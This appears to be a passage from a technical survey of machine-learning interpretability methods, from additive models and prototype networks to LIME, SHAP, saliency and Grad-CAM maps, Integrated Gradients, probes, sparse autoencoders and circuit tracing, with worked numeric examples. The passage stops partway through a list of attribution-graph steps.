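In the simplest version, each function assigns a small number of points. Rudin shows a five-line score, produced by a learning algorithm, for predicting arrest within three years of release. It adds one point for having at least two prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and no other points scores 2, a predicted risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, a predicted risk of 26.9%.

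More flexible versions let each function be a curve that users can plot. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) describes the explainable boosting machine, which cycles through the variables and improves one curve at a time. A purely additive model can't represent an effect that exists only when two conditions hold together, like the AND gate in the previous section. Designers can add terms for pairs of variables, but this gives users more charts to read.

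Researchers have used additive models to predict the risk of death from pneumonia, the task in which a model learned that asthma lowers the risk. In an additive model, this mistake would appear as a negative term for asthma, and a doctor who knew how hospitals treat such patients could spot it. Deleting the term would not fully repair the model. The model would then assign asthma no effect on risk, but an untreated patient with asthma is presumably at higher risk. Researchers cannot estimate how much higher from the data, because the hospitals treated these patients.

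### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models like these, and that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. She limits this claim mainly to tables of meaningful variables. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable models helped the team find and correct problems in the data, which significantly improved the predictions. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest to build and explain a black box that predicts loan defaults. One team won a prize with an additive model instead, and Rudin reports that the interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes.

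Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate transparent models to exist. For a given dataset, the Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Very different algorithms often perform about equally well, which suggests that the set is often large, and a large set probably contains a simple model. This is a reason to look for one, but it does not guarantee success, because Rudin only suspects that large sets are common, and a simple model may be hard to find even if it exists.

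The Trepan results are compatible with her view. Trepan's trees, with at most 15 questions, came within about three percentage points of the networks' accuracy on all four tasks. The networks also beat C4.5's trees on all four, but this was because the standard program had failed to find readable models that were nearly as accurate as the networks.

Simple models also leave less room for clerical error. If staff have an independent 1% chance of entering each item wrongly, about 75% of COMPAS forms, which have 137 items, will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms for a rule list that needs only age, sex and number of prior offences.

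Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a transparent model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate transparent models are on the same task. She acknowledges that transparent models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies would find it hard to profit from a three-rule list. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar case and adds that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, whereas in high-stakes decisions even one error may be too many.

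Neither proposal settles what to do when the black box is more accurate. A hospital would then have to weigh the errors a transparent model adds against those its staff could catch by reading the model. Rudin says she has not encountered a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box, but her examples come mostly from medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data comes in tables.

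### Images

Images and text are harder cases. A rule about the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing to a reader. Guidotti and colleagues note that the leading methods for images and text convert them into lists of numbers and typically use models that are hard to interpret. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and she proposes building a readable step into the network.

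*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents ProtoPNet, which classifies a picture by comparing its parts with prototypes. An ordinary image network first converts the picture into a 7 × 7 grid with a list of numbers in each cell (*Human-aligned Deep Learning*, 2025). Each prototype is a list of the same length. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest list from a training image of the same class, so that users can see a picture of what it stands for.

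To classify a new picture, the network measures the distance between each prototype and every cell of the grid, then converts the smallest distance for each prototype into a similarity score. It multiplies the scores by learned weights and adds them up for each class. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) quotes one explanation, that a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of particular sparrows in the training data. Chen and colleagues report that the network is about as accurate as the same kind of network without prototypes.

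The final sum is as readable as a points score, but a deep network computes the similarities that go into it. A user who is told that two heads look alike does not know whether the network matched their colour or their shape, so *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes a second method to explain the prototypes.

Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, found that the heat maps in earlier work are also misleading. The maps highlight a small part of the picture, but the match depends on the entire image because the earlier layers have already mixed information from different places. Carmichael and colleagues redesigned the network to limit this mixing. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, found that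 the prototypes for a class are also often near-repeats of each other.

### Language

The company Guide Labs applied a similar idea to text in Steerling-8B, the concept-based language model from the previous section. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the developers built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, from broad topics like sports to narrow ones like ranked-choice ballot counting. They then used a trained program to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with these concepts.

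Just before it chooses a token, an ordinary language model has a list of activations, h, from which it computes a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B rebuilds h as a sum of known concepts from the library, further concepts that the model found during training, and a remainder. The step from h to the scores only multiplies and adds, so the score for a token y also splits into exact parts:

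score(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + φₙ(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ₁(y) is the contribution of concept 1, and ρ(y) is the part that no concept accounts for. Suppose the score for "goal" is 5.0 and the sports concept contributes 3.1 of it. Removing that concept at this step lowers the score to exactly 1.9, whereas a surrogate would give an estimate of this figure.

The exactness covers only the last step. An ordinary deep network still determines how active each concept is, and the paper does not claim that people can understand the entire model. A concept's label may also be incomplete, and the developers give the example of a "sports" concept that carries information about gender. Its contribution to the score would still be exact, but a reader would not know that gender was involved.

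*Steerling-8B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The formula partly addresses this objection, since a concept with a large contribution does change the score. Checking whether the concept matches its label requires separate tests.

The developers compared models trained with and without the concept layer on the same amounts of computing power. The models with the layer predicted text slightly worse, and the gap did not grow as computing power increased a thousandfold. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven standard tests. Three older models trained with about twice as much computing power averaged 48.2, 49.3 and 61.8, and three trained with 4 to 16 times as much averaged between 60.0 and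 67.3.

These results weaken the claim that language needs a completely opaque model, but they do not show that the design would work at the scale of the largest models, such as Kimi K2, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. Compared with this design, the weight-sparse models from the previous section use a simpler computation throughout but have far fewer parameters.

### The survey's verdict, and the 2021 benchmark

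Guidotti and colleagues concluded in 2018 that researchers did not agree on what an explanation is. Some methods returned rules, others a tree or a prototype, and no common definition stated what properties any of them should have. Guidotti and colleagues also found no work that seriously tried to measure how easily people can understand an explanation. Researchers mostly measured size instead, such as the depth of a tree or the number of conditions in a rule, and none of the surveyed papers tested how long people need to understand an explanation.

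Trepan illustrates why a model's size is an imperfect measure of its readability. Craven and Shavlik counted an m-of-n question as n symbols, so "at least five of these ten conditions" counts as ten. Writing the same question as ordinary and/or rules would take 252 combinations of five conditions. Some readers may find the short version easy and others may struggle to see what it implies, but a symbol count doesn't measure that difference.

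Three years later, Bodria and colleagues, including several of the survey's authors, compared methods by experiment. They re-sorted the field by type of data and form of explanation, and measured running time, fidelity, stability (whether similar inputs get similar explanations) and a narrow version of faithfulness. To measure faithfulness, they removed input variables that an explanation rated as important and checked how strongly the ratings correlated with the effect on the black box, on a scale from −1 to 1.

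High fidelity did not guarantee high faithfulness. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple formula around one case, had a fidelity of at least 96% for all three black boxes on both tables, which covered income and credit risk, but its average faithfulness ranged from only 0.03 to 0.34. None of the four methods tested for stability on these tables was "remarkably stable".

The benchmark gave researchers several numbers to compare but no way to combine them into an overall ranking. Bodria and colleagues concluded that it is hard to define a single measure of how well explanations work, particularly when people have to judge the explanations.

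## How do methods explain a single decision or chart a model's behaviour?

The outcome explanation methods in the 2018 survey explain a single decision, and the inspection methods chart one aspect of a model's behaviour. Both are narrower in scope than a surrogate for a whole black box, which has to compress everything the model does into a few rules.

Many of these methods remove part of the input and record how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 such methods differ in only three choices: how to remove part of an input, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to turn the measurements into a score for each part, called an attribution. Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining these choices.

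### One text, two answers

Suppose a model rates how positive a text is, from 0 to 1, and gives these scores:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| "not good" | 0.1 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not" | 0.3 |
| (empty) | 0.5 |

The simplest way to explain the score of 0.1 is to remove one word at a time and see how the score changes. Removing "not" raises it by 0.8, to 0.9, and removing "good" raises it by 0.2, to 0.3, so both words appear to make the text more negative.

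Shapley values give a different answer. They come from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide a group's earnings among its members. Imagine that the members arrive one at a time, and credit each with the change in earnings when they arrive. A member's Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible order of arrival:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

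Here n is the number of members, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out member i. The function v(S) gives the earnings of group S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. To explain a model, researchers treat the inputs as members and the model's output as the earnings. Two words can arrive in two orders:

| Order | Credit to "not" | Credit to "good" |
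|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 |
| "good" first | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| **Average** | **−0.5** | **+0.1** |

The two methods give opposite answers about whether "good" raises or lowers the score, although both calculations are correct. Removing one word shows how the score would change if someone edited the text. Shapley values divide the gap between the full text's score and the empty text's score (0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4) among the words, so they add up to exactly that gap (−0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4). The removal effects add up to −1.0, more than twice the gap.

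A writer who wants a higher score should use the removal effects, because deleting "good" raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3. Someone who has to explain the whole score needs numbers that add up. You can't tell from either pair of numbers that "good" raises the score on its own and lowers it after "not", because one number per word cannot describe an interaction between words. A later section covers how often methods disagree on real models and whether any method could avoid it.

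### LIME

LIME is a method that trains a surrogate around a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It needs only the black box's outputs, and it works as follows:

1. LIME divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a picture.
2. It makes altered copies, often thousands, by removing random selections of these parts. In a text it deletes words, and in a picture it greys out patches.
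3. It runs every copy through the black box and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It selects a few parts, at most K, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from their presence or absence. The coefficients of this formula are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

L(b, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(b, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (b(z) − g(z′))²

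The sum runs over the altered copies z. For each copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts remain, and b(z) is the black box's output. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any formula that uses more than K parts. The closeness weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

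Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The model correctly classified 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME's explanation of one decision gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The test messages had the same quirk, so the problem didn't show up in the test score.

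The user has to choose the neighbourhood, and this choice can reverse an explanation. Take all four versions of the "not good" text, and suppose that each removed word multiplies a version's weight by the same factor. The best linear formula is then:

| Factor for each removed word | Coefficient of "not" | Coefficient of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all versions count equally) | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
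| 0.1 | −0.75 | −0.15 |

With the widest neighbourhood, LIME gives the Shapley values for this example. As the neighbourhood narrows, LIME's values approach the effects of removing one word at a time. At a factor of 0.5, the word "good" appears not to matter.

According to *LIME and Neighborhood*, any definition of the neighbourhood is arbitrary without prior information. One remedy, proposed in *AutoLIME and PWA LIME towards robust explanations of deep dynamical models*, is to tune the width automatically by balancing the formula's fit against its robustness, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each. Explanations also vary with the random copies, which *LIME and Sampling* illustrates with two runs that differ only in the random seed.

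Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. A linear formula may fit badly if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. The chosen parts of the input may also be unable to express the real reason for a decision. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no selection of patches can explain why, because the tone covers the whole picture. LIME can report how well its formula fits (its fidelity), but in the 2021 benchmark it had high fidelity and a low faithfulness score.

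### SHAP, and what "missing" means

Researchers used game theory to explain models before SHAP, the best-known method of this kind. The 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues includes an early example that scores each input's contribution to a single prediction. They classify it under transparent design, even though it works on any black box. They place another set of measures, Quantitative Input Influence, among the inspection methods.

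Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They considered every explanation of the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φₘz′ₘ

where each z′ is 1 if an input is present and 0 if it is missing. LIME's formulas have this form too. Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The attributions and φ₀ must add up to the model's output, and a missing input must get zero. The third condition concerns a change to the model. If an input's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, its attribution must not fall.

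They also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses different weights. A version with k of the m parts present needs the weight

π = (m − 1) / [ C(m, k) × k × (m − k) ]

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from m. For a four-word text, versions with one word or three words get a weight of ¼, and versions with two words get ⅛. The full and empty texts get infinite weight, so the formula has to match them exactly. A version with one word left therefore counts as much as a version with one word missing, whereas LIME would give it less weight for being further from the original. This variant, Kernel SHAP, leaves the user no neighbourhood to choose.

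The user must still decide what "missing" means. You can delete a word from a text, but a loan model cannot run without an income, so something has to replace the missing value. Suppose that half of a bank's applicants have missed a payment, and that these are exactly the people who rent. The bank's model outputs 1 for anyone who has missed a payment and 0 for everyone else, and it ignores housing. For an applicant who rents and has missed a payment, the Shapley values depend on the replacement:

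| Replacement for a missing value | Missed payment | Rents |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a reference applicant, who owns a home and has never missed a payment (baseline) | +1 | 0 |
| Values of randomly chosen applicants (marginal) | +0.5 | 0 |
| Values of applicants who match this one on the known inputs (conditional) | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The conditional version splits the credit equally because learning that someone rents reveals that they have missed a payment. A reader could easily conclude that the bank penalises tenants, the same mistake that an unfaithful surrogate caused earlier.

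In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on real data to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements. The finished model used only three of them, but conditional Shapley values still gave credit to the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer Shapley values computed against a baseline, which give unused inputs zero credit.

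Using a baseline can make an attribution depend on how the data are coded. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) explain a linear model's prediction for a man, using zero as the baseline for every input. Being male gets an attribution of 0 if the data record men as 0, but −10 if they record men as 1, even though the man and the model's predictions are the same in both cases.

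Covert and colleagues favour the conditional version, arguing that only it is consistent with the standard rules of probability. It also avoids running the model on combinations of inputs that do not occur. The right choice depends on what the user wants to know. Someone checking whether a model uses race needs the marginal or baseline version, which cannot give credit to an input the model ignores. The conditional version is better for finding out what an input reveals about the likely output, whether or not the model uses that input.

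The conditional version is also harder to compute, because the user rarely knows how the inputs depend on one another and has to estimate it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates this dependence with neural networks trained in advance to make predictions from tables, so one opaque model is used to explain another. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists another option, which is to draw the replacements according to the causes and effects among the inputs, but the user has to know what these are.

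Every version needs much more computation as inputs are added, since each extra input doubles the number of subsets. Programs that work on any model therefore test a random sample of subsets, and their answers vary from run to run. Faster programs use the structure of a particular type of model. For a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value of an input is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average value.

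### Gradients and saliency maps

A picture has too many pixels to remove one by one. An analyst with access to the network's internals can instead compute the gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used this to draw saliency maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They started from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given picture I₀ a linear formula approximates its score for class c:

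S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

In this formula, b is a constant. The map shows the size of w at each pixel or, for a colour picture, the largest of the three colour values.

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, not how much each part of the input contributed. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) point out in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* that the gradient of a linear classifier is the same for every picture. A gradient map would look identical for a photograph of a robin and a blank wall, so it cannot show which parts of the photograph mattered. The problem is smaller in deep networks, but their maps are often diffuse, with strong responses in irrelevant areas.

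The user also chooses which output to differentiate. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score for a class instead of its probability, because the probability of "dog" can rise when the score for "cat" falls. A map based on probability may therefore highlight the cat.

### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) produces a smoother map from a network's last layers. A convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, applies small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a grid of activations that records where it responded. In some of these networks, the last step scores each class by averaging each grid, multiplying the average by that class's weight for the grid, and adding up the results. CAM applies the same weights to the grids before averaging, which shows which parts of the picture contributed to the score.

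Most networks do not end this way. Developers who want to use CAM on them have to change the design and train the network again, and in one comparison this raised the share of pictures with a wrong label from 30.4% to 33.4%. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) removed this requirement in *Grad-CAM* by using gradients in place of the weights:

αₖ = the average of ∂y/∂Aᵏ over all cells of grid k

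map = ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + … )

Here y is the score for the chosen class, Aᵏ is grid k, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, so the program stretches it to cover the picture.

On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for the class "cat" and the dog for the class "dog". Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, gave nearly identical maps for both classes. Grad-CAM's map was too coarse to show which details of the cat mattered, so Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the two maps. The combined map highlighted the stripes that distinguish a tiger cat.

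Using the ReLU is also a choice. Suppose that in one cell a grid for stripes has the value 2 and a grid for collars has the value 1, and that their weights for "tiger cat" are 0.5 and −1.5. The weighted sum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the cell looks irrelevant even though it contains evidence both for and against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues keep only positive values because they want to locate the object, and maps without the ReLU located it less well. Someone investigating why a network missed a tiger cat would want to keep the negative values.

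The choice of layer also matters. Maps from earlier layers distinguish less well between classes, while a cell in the last layer can draw on a much larger area of the image than the patch it covers on the map. A map that highlights the right object is plausible, but it may not depend on what the network has learned. A later section describes tests that check this by randomising the network's weights.

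### Learned masks and unnatural pictures

Fong and Vedaldi proposed searching for the smallest region whose deletion makes the network stop recognising an object. Their program adjusts a mask m, which has a value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep) for every pixel u, to minimise

λ × Σ (1 − m(u)) + b_c(Φ(x; m))

The first term penalises deleting pixels. In the second, Φ(x; m) is the picture after deletion, and b_c is the network's score for class c. A larger λ makes the deleted region smaller. The mask for a picture of a plate of chocolate sauce covered the spoon, which suggests that the network had learned to associate spoons with chocolate sauce.

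Others can check the mask because it is a direct edit to the picture. In a photograph of a truck, a competing method highlighted the back bumper, but when Fong and Vedaldi deleted the bumper, the network's score for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Deleting a region that their own mask suggested lowered the score sharply.

The user has to decide what it means to "delete" part of a picture. Fong and Vedaldi tried replacing it with a constant colour, adding random noise and blurring it. With a constant colour, one mask added sharp marks to the sky instead of deleting the pole it was supposed to find. Another mask, which combined all three kinds of deletion, drew swirls around the rim of a cup. Both fooled the network in much the same way as adversarial examples do. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by preferring blur, making the masks smooth, and requiring them to work even when the picture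 shifts by a few pixels.

Guidotti and colleagues extend the warning to black boxes in general. Inputs that trigger nonsensical outputs almost never occur in normal use, but an explanation method that alters inputs can easily produce them. Guidotti and colleagues advise that an explanation should hold for more than one alteration, and that the alterations should resemble natural ones. LIME clearly runs this risk because it greys out random patches of an image. If the score then falls, the patch may have been important, or the network may never have been trained on images with greyed-out patches.

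### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients is a method for avoiding both misleading local gradients and arbitrary rules for dividing credit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) derived it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* from two conditions, which they call axioms:

- **Sensitivity:** if an input and a baseline differ in one variable and get different outputs, that variable must get a non-zero attribution.
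- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions.

The plain gradient fails the sensitivity condition. For example, the function b(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give x no importance, even though lowering x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

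Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂b(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the baseline turns into the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in output. The attributions always add up to this change. In practice, a program adds up the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the attributions add up to the change in output, and using more points if they don't.

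The "not good" text shows how this differs from a plain gradient. Suppose words could be partly present, with n for "not" and g for "good" each ranging from 0 to 1, and the score were 0.5 − 0.2n + 0.4g − 0.6ng. This formula gives all four scores in the first table. At the full text, the gradients are −0.8 for "not" and −0.2 for "good", the same as the effects of removing one word. Averaged along the straight line from the empty text to the full text, they are −0.5 and +0.1, the same as the Shapley values.

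Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do not always match. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual inputs. Shapley values give each input ½, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed from zero to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

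The baseline is the main choice left to the user. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture for image networks, since it contains no objects. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with this baseline a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero. If a network recognises a black beetle on white paper, the map will leave the beetle's body blank and may highlight the paper. With a white baseline, the paper gets zero and all the attribution can go to the beetle.

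Implementation invariance prevents irrelevant details of the code from affecting the explanation, which some competing methods fail to do. But it also requires a method to give the same explanation for the two multiplication programs described earlier. The method's attributions describe the function the network computes but cannot show how the network computes it.

Attributions can still expose faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, and found that several atoms got identical attributions despite having different neighbours. This led them to a design flaw that kept the network from combining information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. They also found that a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need used the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

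### Charting the effect of one input

The inspection methods in the survey include charts of how a model's output varies with an input across a whole dataset. A partial dependence plot takes one input, sets it to the same value v for every case, and averages the outputs:

PD(v) = [ b(v, rest of case 1) + … + b(v, rest of case n) ] / n

The program repeats this for a range of values and joins the results into a curve. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot uses the same outputs but draws a separate line for each case.

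The average can hide opposite effects. Suppose half the texts contain "not", and the sentiment model reads only the words "not" and "good". Adding "good" raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9 in texts without "not" and lowers it from 0.3 to 0.1 in texts with "not". The ICE plot shows both changes, while the partial dependence plot shows only the average score rising from 0.4 to 0.5.

Here the user chooses the dataset. If 90% of the texts contain "not", adding "good" lowers the average from 0.32 to 0.18, so the same model appears to treat "good" as a negative word.

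Correlated inputs cause a more serious problem, because the plot, like Trepan, combines values that never occur together. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are 25 and have worked for 2 years, and the other half are 55 and have worked for 30. The model predicts a 30% risk of default for the younger group and 10% for the older group. To plot the effect of years worked, the program also has to run the model on 25-year-olds who have worked for 30 years. The training data included no such people, so the model's output could be anything. Suppose it is 90% for them, and 10% for 55-year-olds who have worked for 2 years.

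| | Worked 2 years | Worked 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 | 30% | 90% (impossible) |
| Aged 55 | 10% (not in the data) | 10% |
| **Partial dependence** | **20%** | **50%** |

The plot shows risk rising steeply with years worked, although the bank's applicants who have worked longer are safer. The online textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* advises caution in such cases, and *PDP and Correlated Features* illustrates the problem with simulated data. An ICE plot has the same flaw, because the line for each 25-year-old runs through the impossible cases.

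*Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* recommends an alternative, the ALE plot, which divides the range of an input into short intervals. Within each interval, the program uses only the cases that fall there, moves each from the lower end to the upper end, and averages the change in output. A 25-year-old might move from one year worked to three, but never to 30. The program then adds up these averages from left to right. The user has to choose the intervals, and if they are too wide, the impossible cases return.

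### Which methods are still in use

These methods were still in use in 2025 and 2026, mostly on different kinds of model. SHAP is a standard tool for models that make predictions from tables, especially ensembles of decision trees, for which a fast version exists. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional version as standard, but many programs use the marginal version because it is easier to compute. LIME is still common on tables and short texts. Partial dependence and ICE plots are also used mainly on tables, and scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, documents them in *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*.

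Researchers often use Grad-CAM on convolutional image networks, including those that analyse medical scans. Integrated Gradients works on any network whose gradients are available, including language models. It doesn't work on ensembles of trees, because their output changes in jumps. Researchers now use plain gradient maps mostly as a baseline for newer methods.

These methods suit large language models less well. Outsiders cannot compute gradients for a model whose weights are secret, so they can only change the prompt and observe the response. Each token in a response also needs its own explanation. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a translation system, they had to attribute each piece of the German translation separately to pieces of the English original. They acknowledge that such scores leave out how the inputs interact and what logic the network uses.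 Researchers who study a network's internals try to recover that logic.

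## How do newer tools read a network's internals, and are they opaque themselves?

The attribution methods in the previous section relate a network's output to its input. Most tools that became prominent after the 2018 survey work on the activations in between. Some are simple formulas, but many are neural networks, including language models that describe another model's activations in words.

### Probes

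A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. To find out whether a language model registers that a text is about law, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model and records the activations h at one layer. The usual probe then computes

p(legal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the products. Training adjusts w and b and leaves the model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on activations that it was not trained on. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, for example, trained probes to predict facts about 160 invented people and tested them on 40 others.

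A probe's high accuracy shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Suppose one layer of a loan model outputs two numbers. The first records whether the applicant has missed a payment, and the second records whether they rent. The next layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0. A probe can read housing status from the second number with 100% accuracy, yet changing that number never changes a decision. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists as one of the field's recurring errors that researchers test whether a concept can be decoded and then report that the network computes it.

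A probe with several layers might also compute the property on its own from the words recorded in the activations, which is one reason to keep probes simple.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the researcher has to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead looks for features without being told what they are. Assuming superposition, it rebuilds each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It has two parts:

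encoder: z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

decoder: ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The list z has one number for each entry in the SAE's dictionary, and each column of W₂ is the direction for one entry. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … )

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has one term that penalises errors in rebuilding the activations and another that penalises using many dictionary entries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. The dictionary had 73,728 entries, 32 times the number of activations in the layer. Depending on the setting, between 80 and 320 entries were active at a time.

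The three arrows from the earlier example of superposition show why the second term is needed. An input with features A and B is stored as (½, √3/2). If the SAE has learned the three arrows, z = (1, 1, 0) rebuilds this exactly. But the arrows sum to zero, so z = (2, 2, 1) does too. The penalty is 2λ for the first answer and 5λ for the second, so training favours the correct one.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate strengths. If only A is present, with a strength of 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, that gives a strength of 0.9 instead of 1. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries.

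Neither term in the loss measures whether people can interpret the directions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the loss would be just as low if nobody could. A low loss also doesn't guarantee that the rebuilt activations affect the model in the same way as the originals. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) tried to make a model behave as if its prompt had been different. The results suggest that reproducing the activations from the altered prompt may not be enough, and that training directly on the outputs from that prompt works better.

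### Circuits

An SAE lists parts but does not show how they work together. To find that out, researchers look for circuits.

Researchers can find a circuit by ablation. They remove one component, for example by setting its activations to zero, and keep it out if the output barely changes. Repeating this leaves the components that seem to matter.

Patching replaces an activation instead of removing it. An earlier section described a small model that closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A researcher could run that model on a string that opens with a single mark and on one that opens with a double mark, then repeat the first run with one component's activation copied from the second. If the model now closes the string with a double mark, that component carries information about the type of mark.

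A large model has too many connections to patch one at a time. Edge attribution patching, a method that *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) extends, uses gradients to estimate the effects together:

effect ≈ (patched activation − original activation) × gradient of the output

This shortcut has the same weakness as a gradient map. If the output is flat around the original activation, the estimate is zero, even when the patch would change the output.

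### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another as a model processes one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built such graphs for models made by the company Anthropic. Each layer of these models has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. The method works as follows:

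1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the feed-forward steps. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features.
2. They substitute the transcoder for the feed-forward steps, which gives a "replacement model". For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.
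3. For the prompt under study, they add the transcoder's leftover errors back in and fix the attention pattern at its values from the original run. The output then matches the original exactly.
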